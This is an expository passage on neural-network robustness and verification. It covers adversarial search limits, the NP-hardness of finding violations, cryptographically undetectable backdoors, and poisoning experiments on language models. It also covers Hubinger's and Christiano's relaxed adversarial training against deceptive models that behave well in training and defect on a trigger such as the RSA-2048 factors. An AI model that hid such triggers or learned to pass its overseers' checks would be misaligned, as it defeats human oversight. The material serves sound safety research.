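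Watching how the search behaves doesn't replace a stronger search either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps for two adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST. At an attack radius of 0.1, the networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) and similar pass rates (72.98% and 75.26%). At a radius of 0.2, their pass rates were 8.35% and 68.24%. The experiment mainly shows that results at one radius are a poor guide to results at a larger one.

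*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this literature, still lists masking as an open problem. Defences that clean images with diffusion models have had the same difficulty as PixelDefend because standard tools calculated the wrong gradients through them. The review found no single test procedure that covers ordinary networks, randomised networks, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

### Defences that have held up

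Some defences have survived much stronger searches. AutoAttack lowered the pass rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Because the attacks work in quite different ways, this result and the SPSA result together suggest that PGD misses few violations on that network.

One likely reason is that a working search during training discourages some kinds of masking. In the two-class example, doubling the scores raises the loss that PGD finds at $x=1$ from 1.31 to 2.13, so a training step would push the scores back down. Only a much larger jump would take the network to the region where PGD fails. A weak search doesn't discourage masking in this way. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a single-step attack led to masking unless the attack started from a random point.

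Even when attacks agree, they may all miss the same violations. Croce and Hein's best evidence on how many AutoAttack misses comes from an MNIST network. AutoAttack found no violation for 93.96% of test images, and the network was proven robust for 93.32%, so AutoAttack missed violations for at most 0.64%. But the network's designers had trained it to be easy to prove robust, which may also have made it easy to search for violations. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has no comparable proof.

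### No fast search finds every violation

Even without masking, finding a violation can be too hard for any fast method, as the co-NP-completeness result in the first section implies. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove the matching result for violations, that deciding whether a ReLU network has one is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer and one output. Their proof repairs gaps in a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues.

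NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. In 3SAT, a standard example, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a simple way to turn such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause gets four ReLUs. Three add 1/3 for each true part of the clause, and the fourth subtracts any excess over 1/3, so the clause contributes 1/3 to the output if it is true and 0 if it is false.

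Inputs between 0 and 1 offer no way round this, because rounding them to the nearest whole number never lowers the output. With $m$ clauses, of which at least $u$ are false under every choice, the largest output is exactly

$$\max_x g(x)=\frac{m-u}{3}.$$

For 100 clauses, the output can exceed 33, violating the requirement, exactly when some choice satisfies every clause, and any violation reveals such a choice. A fast search that always found a violation when one existed would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly and prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

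*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time search can guarantee finding an output at least a thousandth as large as the maximum on every network.

These results concern worst-case networks built from logic puzzles, which ordinary training doesn't produce. But Soltanalian shows that hard cases remain when a little noise is added to the weights, so they don't depend on fine tuning. He starts with weights between −1 and 1 and adds random noise to each, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, every exact verifier is still slow on average over the noise for some starting networks.

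He also says that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard. They might be easier if they have, for example, few inputs, few units that can switch on or off within the input set, or wide margins produced by training. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem becomes easy when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The difference between AD-CERT and its teacher is consistent with this, because both have the same design but the verifier could handle only the one trained for proofs.

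### Violations hidden with cryptography

A dishonest trainer can hide violations from every efficient search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid.

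A trainer who holds the secret key can alter any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing some of the altered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, the theorem guarantees that for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect by querying the network.

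Suppose the original classifier had no violations. The altered classifier has a violation near every input, but its attack pass rate under any efficient search would be essentially the same as the original's. This holds even if the search can read the weights, although someone who reads them might notice the signature checker.

A second construction also hides the backdoor from anyone who can read the weights. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, in which the hidden weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The trainer draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Adding the secret pattern to an input flips the sign of every hidden feature, which flips the classification. In this construction, anyone who sees one altered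 input alongside its original can work out the secret pattern.

This also limits verifiers. A fast verifier can't tell honest networks of this kind from backdoored ones, so if it often certified the honest ones as robust, it would falsely certify the backdoored ones about as often. A fast verifier that never gives a false certification must therefore fail to certify almost all the honest networks.

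Both theorems assume a malicious trainer, and neither shows that ordinary training produces such violations. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which anyone can exploit without a key. The second construction also doesn't cover most networks, because their hidden layers go through further training. A customer could block this construction by supplying the random numbers. Another defence is to average the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This removes violations up to a chosen size without having to find them, but reduces accuracy somewhat.

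Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers whether an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples could install a cryptographic trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore could not install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

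Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a rule about sequences of 16 numbers, and training included 10,000 sequences that satisfied it. When the rule depended on one secret position, the models applied it to new sequences with 86 to 94% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, they scored 82 to 87% on the training sequences but about 50% on new ones, which is chance. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule. This is some evidence that ordinary training on labels is unlikely to produce a cryptographic trigger by accident.

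In that argument, the defender already has examples of the trigger, but a search has to find them first. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when the input contained all of several fixed strings. An existing method that searches for triggers using the model's weights found examples good enough to recover this rule for up to eight strings. With ten, most runs failed to recover it even from 10,000 examples, although the trigger involved no cryptography.

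## Does a requirement met around the training data hold elsewhere?

If PGD always found the worst input in every cube, and training removed every violation found, the network would meet the requirement around each training image. It could still fail around new images, under changes that the cubes leave out, or in the real situations that its inputs are supposed to represent.

### New images

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, define the robust generalisation gap for an attack $A$ as

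$$\text{Gap}_A=\text{RobAcc}^A_{\text{train}}-\text{RobAcc}^A_{\text{test}},$$

where RobAcc is the attack pass rate on the training or test images.

Extra training rarely hurts test accuracy much in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate tenfold after the 100th and 150th. The pass rate on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates to pass rates.

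| Dataset | Radius | Best pass rate | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is noisy, with a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five passes.

A weak search doesn't explain the decline. When a network overfits to FGSM, a stronger attack on the training images exposes the problem. Here, training and testing use the same attack, and the decline doesn't appear on the training images. Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images even rose from 86.1% to 86.6%.

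The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. On a smaller network, they used 1,000 images held out from training to choose the stopping point, and the pass rate came within 0.2 points of the highest reached during training. Early stopping also made plain PGD training perform as well as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a significant further improvement.

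*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the decline to memorisation. Its experiment shuffled the labels of training images that the paper classes as unlearnable. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these images, including those with wrong labels, and its test results rose and fell just as they had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images seriously damaged the test results. The network therefore seems to learn nothing from the unlearnable images that carries over to new images.

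The gap on CIFAR-10 is now much smaller. Luo and colleagues report 2.86 points there and 8.72 on ImageNet. But a network that failed around every training and test image would also have a gap of zero, and theirs withstands AutoAttack on only 54.56% of CIFAR-10 test images and 42.85% of ImageNet ones. Because the CIFAR-10 gap is so small, the network must also fail around many of the training images.

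### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that for some data the need for extra training examples is unavoidable. In their main model, an input consists of $d$ numbers, whose averages are the list θ for one class and −θ for the other. Each number has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

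Take $d=10{,}000$, let every entry of θ be 1, and let σ be 5. Each number in an input is mostly noise, but together the numbers are enough to identify the class. A learner with one labelled example can use that example, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score in favour of the right class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare.

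An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can lower the score by as much as 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their average size is about 4.1, so the attack subtracts about 20,300 and almost every input is misclassified. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1 and the average size of the weights to about 1.17. The attack now subtracts 5,800, which leaves a score of about 4,200 with a standard deviation of 700. So 25 examples are enough for robustness, while one was enough for ordinary accuracy.

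Schmidt and colleagues show that averaging about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough if σ grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. When σ does grow at that rate, every learning method needs at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so this lower bound holds even if the attacker knows nothing about the trained classifier.

The number of training examples needed depends heavily on the data. In a second model of the data, every number is either 1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are close to this, since most pixels are nearly black or white, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had learned to round pixels this way. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues measured a pass rate of 47% on test images, about 50 points below the rate on training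 images.

### The bounds of 2026

Two recent proofs seem to contradict this. Both use the VC dimension $V$ of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best earlier bound on the data needed for robust learning was exponential in $V$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reduced it to the order of

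$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

examples, for an error of at most η with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that some classifier in the class meets the requirement perfectly. It is the same as the bound for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever the set of allowed changes.

The results are compatible because these bounds have to hold for the worst distribution of data. Linear classifiers through the origin with 10,000 input features have a VC dimension of 10,000, so for a 1% error the formula gives about a million examples for both ordinary and robust learning. The Gaussian data are so easy that ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs 25. Both numbers are far below the bound, so it doesn't rule out a large difference between them.

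Both proofs also replace the single trained model with a vote among several models. Montasser cites an earlier result that for some classes with $V=1$, no method that outputs a single member of the class can learn robustly. A vote helps because different models tend to fail at different points. Suppose 100 models each have one violation in the cube around an image, all in different places. Every model fails the requirement, but at most one is wrong on any given input, so the majority is right throughout the cube.

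Hanneke and Shaeiri train a model on every possible subset of the data and have the models vote. They then bound the number of training examples the vote would get wrong if it had been trained without them. Each such example has an attacked version that this vote gets wrong. Every model trained on the example classifies that version correctly, because training left no errors on attacked versions of its training examples, while at least half of the models trained without it are wrong. An error on that version therefore shows that the model wasn't trained on the example. A class with a small VC dimension $V$ can't produce enough different patterns of error for many such examples to exist, so there are at most $60V$ of them, however large the dataset.

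In practice, a random selection of subsets can replace the full set, but the number of models needed may still be exponential in $V$. Montasser proves that for some classes, any method that can only call a robust trainer needs exponentially many models, however much data it has. The bounds are also of little use for current image classifiers, whose VC dimension is typically far larger than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would reduce robust overfitting in real networks.

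Another line of theory measures the complexity of a class of networks by how well it can fit random noise. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a result that robust bounds must get worse as the number of inputs grows, unless the problem has extra structure. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the extra complexity caused by the attack need not grow with a network's width or depth, whereas earlier bounds on it did. This result limits only the extra complexity, so the total can still be large if the ordinary complexity is large.

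### Changes outside the cube

Within a cube of radius 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Other input sets limit the total change (the ℓ1 norm) or the square root of the sum of squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). With pixel values from 0 to 1, a total change of 12 is enough to turn four pixels of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white, which puts the image far outside the cube. A corner of the cube has a total change of about 96, well over an ℓ1 limit of 12. Neither the cube nor this ℓ1 set contains the other, so even a proof for one doesn't cover the other.

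*Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Average robustness across the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under the ℓ∞ cube alone, and robustness to the worst of the norms was 23.5 points lower. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to models trained on the cube. The size of these drops depends on the radii, since attacks with a large enough radius defeat any classifier.

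Some robustness does carry over to other kinds of attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans images before classifying them. It was tuned only on the ℓ∞ cube, yet on CIFAR-10 it reached 65.11% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks with a total change of 12, and 73.57% against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. These figures may overstate its robustness, because attacks on earlier cleaning defences often failed for lack of correct gradients.

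New classes of image cause a similar drop. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adversarially tuned the prompts of a model that matches images to text. Averaged over 11 datasets, the model correctly classified 27.48% of attacked images from classes used in tuning and 15.65% from new classes. Much of this drop occurs without an attack, since accuracy on unmodified images also fell, from 60.04% to 38.98%. Among images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell only from about 46% to 40%.

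*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that adding training data improved robustness to changes of artistic style much more than robustness to noise, blur and weather. The paper attributes this to large collections containing drawings and other renditions but few corrupted photographs. If so, the extra data helps mainly because it includes some of the changes that were meant to be new to the model.

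An obvious response is to test against more kinds of change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against one attack on the cube and tests them on 23 types of perturbation across six datasets. Those types are still only a sample of the possible changes, and the paper acknowledges that a gap with the real world remains.

### Near the data, or everywhere

All these requirements are local, meaning they apply only near particular images. Those images stand in for the full set of inputs, which nobody can write down.

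The rules for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance network, are global, meaning that they apply whether or not the training data contains similar situations. Under Property 3, for example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

Enforcing the requirement only in small cubes around the training points would be a poor substitute for enforcing it across the whole input space. If each of the network's five sensor readings is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a cube of radius 0.01 has a volume of $0.02^5$, or 3.2 billionths, so cubes around a million training points cover at most 0.32% of the space. This would matter less for photographs, because almost all of their input space is meaningless noise, but for a controller, most of the uncovered space could be real encounters between aircraft.

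The weakness of a global property is that it usually requires less than local robustness does. For example, a network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy Property 3 everywhere. Local robustness can require the exact right answer because the training example includes it.

Engineers also cannot simply extend local robustness to the whole input space by requiring every nearby pair of points to share a label. If the space is connected, this would force the classifier to give one label everywhere, because any change of label puts differently labelled points arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows label changes only near the decision boundary.

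The output condition matters too. Flinkow and colleagues distinguish between keeping a network's outputs nearly constant under small input changes and keeping its label correct, and cite evidence that training for one kind of robustness doesn't necessarily give another. A network that ignored its input would meet the first condition because its outputs would never change, but it would mislabel nine in ten images in a balanced ten-class dataset.

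### From metres to network inputs

Even a global rule must be translated before a search can use it. People state requirements in metres, speeds or meanings, but a network receives plain numbers, often rescaled. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the real-world problem to proofs about the network's numbers. The name comes from the embedding function, which turns a real-world quantity into network inputs.

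Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step the wind speed shifts by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, $c(x,y)$. The car must never leave the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove this from a rule about the network alone:

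$$|c(x,y)+2x-y|<1.25\quad\text{whenever } |x|\le3.25 \text{ and } |y|\le3.25.$$

A short calculation shows why the rule is enough. Let $p_t$ be the position at step $t$, $e_t$ the sensor error and $w$ the next shift in the wind. Without steering or a wind shift, the car would repeat its last movement, $p_{t+1}-p_t$. Its next position is therefore

$$p_{t+2}=2p_{t+1}-p_t+c(x,y)+w.$$

The readings are $x=p_{t+1}+e_{t+1}$ and $y=p_t+e_t$. Writing $r$ for $c(x,y)+2x-y$, the positions cancel and leave

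$$p_{t+2}=r+w-2e_{t+1}+e_t.$$

The size of this is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25 from the centre, so the rule applies again, and the argument repeats indefinitely. The car only has to start safely, for example at rest in the centre in still air.

The network, however, never sees metres. The program first converts each reading to $(x+4)/8$, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes 0 to 1. For network inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, the same rule is

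$$|f(z_1,z_2)+16z_1-8z_2-4|<1.25$$

for both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

Suppose a programmer sets these limits correctly but forgets to convert the formula, and trains the network to keep $f(z_1,z_2)+2z_1-z_2$ close to zero. The network could satisfy this exactly, and a perfect search would find no violation. But even in still air with a perfect sensor, the car would steer to the point where the network's input is zero, which is 4 metres from the centre and 1 metre off the road.

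Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, lets engineers write the rule once, in metres, together with the conversion. It then generates the training loss, the questions for a verifier and the statement for a theorem prover. Without Vehicle, engineers usually write the rule separately for each tool and judge informally whether the versions agree.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves in four theorem provers that the car stays safe for unlimited time. It also proves the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, modelled in continuous time. Such proofs still depend on the model of the world. The car's theorem does not cover a gust that shifts the wind by 2 in one step.

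### A ball with one sentence in it

The conversion is harder to write down for language. A language classifier may turn each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a search can look for violations in a small ball around that embedding. Every point near a photograph is also an image, but sentences are discrete. Flinkow and colleagues warn that a ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence.

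There are only finitely many sentences of up to, say, 50 words, so a small enough ball around one sentence's embedding contains no other sentence's embedding, unless two are identical. Suppose a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is a machine, and the embeddings are (0.20, 0.70) for "Are you a robot?", (0.50, 0.70) for "Am I talking to a machine?" and (0.20, 0.45) for "Do you sell robots?" A search within 0.05 of the first embedding reaches neither of the other two. Any violation it finds elsewhere in the ball may be at a point that no sentence maps to, and a network that passes the search may still fail on "Am I talking to a machine?"

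Enlarging the region to 0.30 in each direction includes the second question, but also the third, which needs a different answer. A narrow box around the first two points includes the second question without the third. Flinkow and colleagues credit an earlier team led by Marco Casadio with first arguing for using boxes systematically in training and verification. The box still depends on which paraphrases someone collected, and a differently worded question can fall outside it.

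## What if the failing input cannot be produced during training?

Some failing inputs can't be produced during training because they contain something that nobody has yet, such as next year's news or the solution to an unsolved problem. A search that has to return an actual input won't find these, however long it runs. A question like "Am I talking to a machine?" is different, because anyone who thinks of it can write it down and train on it.

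Paul Christiano suggested asking the adversary to describe the situation instead of producing the input. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) turned this suggestion into a formal training penalty and set out what would have to be true for it to work.

### Which failures count

Christiano limits the for-all requirement to catastrophic failures. A model can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful at all, and still count as behaving acceptably. He wants acceptable behaviour to meet two conditions:

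- A model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average is good enough.
- Requiring a model to behave acceptably at all times doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Hubinger suggests that acceptable behaviour might include letting people correct the model, not deceiving them, or being myopic, which roughly means pursuing only the task at hand and ignoring later effects.

Robust image classification seems to fail the second condition, since the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Avoiding catastrophes may reduce performance less, because in many tasks a model that is unsure can safely do nothing. In other tasks doing nothing is dangerous, as when a collision-avoidance system fails to act and causes a crash.

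Hubinger expects the ordinary training loss of any safe system to include acceptability, but he doesn't think this is enough. It guarantees acceptability only on average, and only if the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training.

### A trigger that is easy to check and hard to produce

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody had found when Hubinger wrote, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them.

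Suppose a model behaves acceptably on every input except those that contain the prime factors of a particular large number. Christiano called this a simple but silly example. To produce a violation, a search would have to factor the number. Guessing is hopeless, because if each factor has 1,024 binary digits, a random prime of that length has about one chance in 10³⁰⁵ of being right. But someone may publish the factors after the model goes into use, and the model could then receive them as input.

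Hubinger is concerned about deception. A model might have a goal that its developers didn't intend, and behave well during training so that they don't change it. Such a model could wait to misbehave until it sees a trigger that can't occur in training. The trigger could be anything that is easier to recognise than to produce. One of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether a proof existed, so a search couldn't even show that the trigger was possible.

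The digital-signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also have triggers that are easy to check and hard to produce, but the trainer has a key for producing them, and nobody has such a key for RSA-2048.

Christiano pointed out a possible weakness in such models. Gradient descent improves only the parts of a model that affect its behaviour on training inputs, so any part capable of intelligent misbehaviour must also do something during training. He thinks the model must in some sense be checking for its trigger then too, and failing to find it each time. Someone who could read the model's internals might therefore find this check without having an input that contains the trigger.

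### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano calls the description a pseudo-input. Hubinger treats it as a statement α that is true of only some inputs. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a one-line pseudo-input, but nobody can write the input itself.

Christiano asks two things of pseudo-inputs:

- It is still easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
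- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

These conditions are in tension. Allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's task easier, but the model then has to handle more situations, including some that no model could handle. For example, every model fails on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description already includes the failure. Christiano therefore wants to restrict pseudo-inputs to forms such as "an input that contains X".

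Certified training has a similar trade-off. Its interval bounds also cover combinations of hidden values that no input produces. This makes the bounds safe and easy to compute, but a network that meets the requirement on every real input can still fail on the extra combinations.

### Hubinger's penalty

In Christiano's version, an overseer decides whether the model is unacceptable on the adversary's pseudo-input, and the model pays a penalty if the answer is yes. Hubinger wanted likely situations to count for more than unlikely ones. Let $M$ be the model and let $C(M,x)$ mean that it behaves unacceptably on input $x$. For an input drawn from deployment, he approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour as

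$$P\big(C(M,x)\big)\approx\max_{\alpha}\ P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big).$$

The product is the probability that the input fits the description and the model behaves unacceptably on it. This can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, so the right-hand side is a lower bound, as with any other search. Suppose one situation comes up once in a million inputs and always causes a failure, while another is equally common and causes a failure half the time. If the two never overlap, the true failure rate is 1.5 per million, but the better of the two descriptions gives only 1 per million.

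For the approximation to be exact, the best description only has to cover all the inputs on which the model fails, and it may cover other inputs too. Hubinger originally wrote that some description must fit the failing inputs precisely, which a reader corrected in the comments. The description "any input at all" covers every failure, but then estimating the second probability is the same as answering the original question.

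The training penalty is the same product for the description that the adversary proposes, $\alpha^*=\mathrm{Adv}(M)$:

$$L_M=P_M\big(\alpha^*(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha^*(x)\big).$$

An amplified version of the model, written $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, supplies all three parts. In the simplest case, this is a person who can consult $M$ while working out an answer. The person first looks for a description of inputs on which $M$ is especially likely to act unacceptably, then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely $M$ is to act unacceptably if one arrives. For the second estimate, Hubinger suggests asking for the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if $M$ acts unacceptably on such an input and refunds the price if no such input arrives.

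Suppose the RSA-2048 trigger has an estimated one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an input, and the model has an estimated 0.9 chance of failing when it does. The penalty is then 0.0000009, but even a penalty this small would mean about 900 failures over a billion inputs. Any acceptable limit on the penalty must therefore account for how long the model will be in use.

In a footnote, Hubinger gives an alternative for a fixed set of deployment inputs, but the printed formula is flawed. Its second factor is the probability that "if α holds, the model fails" is true for at least one input. In logic, this statement is true of any input that doesn't fit α, so the factor will nearly always be 1, even for a model that never fails. The factor should instead be the probability that the model fails on some input that fits α, given that such an input arrives.

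### What would have to be true

The model takes part in overseeing itself, which creates what Hubinger calls the recursion problem: if $M$ behaves unacceptably, its amplified version might do so too. Even if the amplified version behaves well, he needs four more things to be true, where ε is the highest failure probability that the developers will accept:

- When the overseer puts the probability of failure below ε, it really is below ε.
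- For any model whose failure probability is above ε, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

The first condition requires good probability estimates for situations nobody can sample. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance, but nobody can run a model on a thousand inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger gives two reasons for hope. The overseer only has to predict whether the model's behaviour will be acceptable, which should depend only on features the model can detect. The overseer can also consult the model, so information about all of those features should be available to it.

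The overseer can start out very uncertain and demand evidence before passing a model. This helps with the second and third conditions, since a bad model then fails unless it can convince the overseer it is safe. But a good model that the overseer can't understand also fails. An incomplete verifier has the same problem when it answers "unknown" for a network that meets its requirement. Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical, and thinks the approach has little chance without much better methods for reading a model's internals.

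Hubinger sketches two ways to make models easier to read. Developers could build a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans and its objective. The overseer would then check that the objective is the right one and that the other two parts don't favour any particular objective. Alternatively, developers could train a model that only predicts and has no objective. A commenter doubted the first idea because intelligent systems may not divide into such parts. Another argued that prediction can itself require planning, since a model forecasting Apple's share price might have to solve a technical problem to judge whether Apple's engineers had solved it. Hubinger's post reports no experiments on trained models, so it doesn't settle either objection.

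For the recursion problem, Hubinger suggests using an earlier, trusted version of the model as the overseer. Suppose oversight works reliably for 1,000 training steps after that version. If the latest model is unacceptable, the overseer can test the model from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After about ten checks, it will have found a step at which the behaviour became unacceptable, and the developers can retrain from just before it. But the developers need to know how many steps oversight stays reliable for. They can't find out by waiting for it to fail, because the overseer wouldn't notice the failure.

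### Could the model learn to pass the check?

One commenter objected that training against the overseer's judgement teaches a model to satisfy that judgement, which may differ from behaving acceptably, and that any remaining bad behaviour would then be harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to trick the overseer. He hoped to use the check to enforce an easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia.

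But ordinary overfitting can also defeat a check. The thermometer encoding defence involved no deception, but its designers trained against a weak search, and a better one found many violations it had missed. Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger search, and their CIFAR-10 network has held up much better. Hubinger's reply is therefore convincing only if the check is strong from the start. Christiano was more cautious about training on failures that people discover by reading a model's internals. Repeated selection might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thinks developers should treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they have great confidence in their methods.

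Another objection is that the penalty refers to deployment, and the situations that arise in deployment depend partly on the finished model, which depends on the descriptions the adversary proposed. Suppose the adversary proposes a dangerous situation and training makes it less likely to arise. The adversary then has less reason to propose it, so training stops working against it, and it becomes likely again. The process might settle in any of several places or never settle. The commenter who raised this objection suggested solving it by asking what would happen if training stopped now and the current model were deployed. That question is well defined at each step, though someone still has to answer it. Hubinger had told this commenter that he preferred to check a property such as myopia directly, without pseudo-inputs.

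The same commenter pointed out that the adversary has to propose a bad situation in advance, which is usually much harder than recognising one when it arrives, as the model does. Hubinger answered that if the model has already worked out when to misbehave, an adversary that can see inside it can find that plan. He acknowledged an exception for models that would start to misbehave only after more thought or new information.

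Some networks, like the bump network in the first section, violate their requirement without any plan to misbehave. Soltanalian's networks, which encode logic puzzles, are a harder case. Anyone who reads the weights can describe the violation as "an input that satisfies every clause", but deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. The pseudo-input is easy to write, so all the difficulty is in estimating its probability, and Hubinger accepts that "the work still has to happen somewhere".

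The commenter also worried that people might have to judge behaviour in future worlds they can't understand, even with powerful assistance. People could make some of these judgements later if behaviour counted as acceptable only if it continued to respond to human feedback.

### Searching the activations instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) keeps the idea of a relaxed search but replaces the written description with a change to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn with developing the idea. They split the model into early layers $f$, which turn an input into activations, and later layers $g$, which turn the activations into an output. The training objective is

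$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner search again uses PGD to look for the change $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on example $x_i$. The outer step then adjusts the parameters θ so that the model gives the right output $y_i$ despite the change. Ordinary adversarial training differs only in adding $\delta_i$ to $x_i$ itself.

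Suppose one activation in the RSA-2048 model is 0 when the check fails and 1 when it succeeds. The later layers respond to this activation, so setting it to 1 triggers the misbehaviour without needing the factors. Training can then change how those layers respond. The altered activation serves the same purpose as the pseudo-input "an input that passes the check", and the search can find it without anyone describing it.

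The limit ε serves the same purpose as Christiano's restriction on pseudo-inputs. A large enough change to the activations can force almost any output, so without a limit no useful model could pass. Casper and colleagues also kept each altered activation within the range that occurred naturally in the same batch of examples. They note that some activations inside these limits still don't correspond to any real input, and think this is why LAT could catch failures that developers haven't foreseen.

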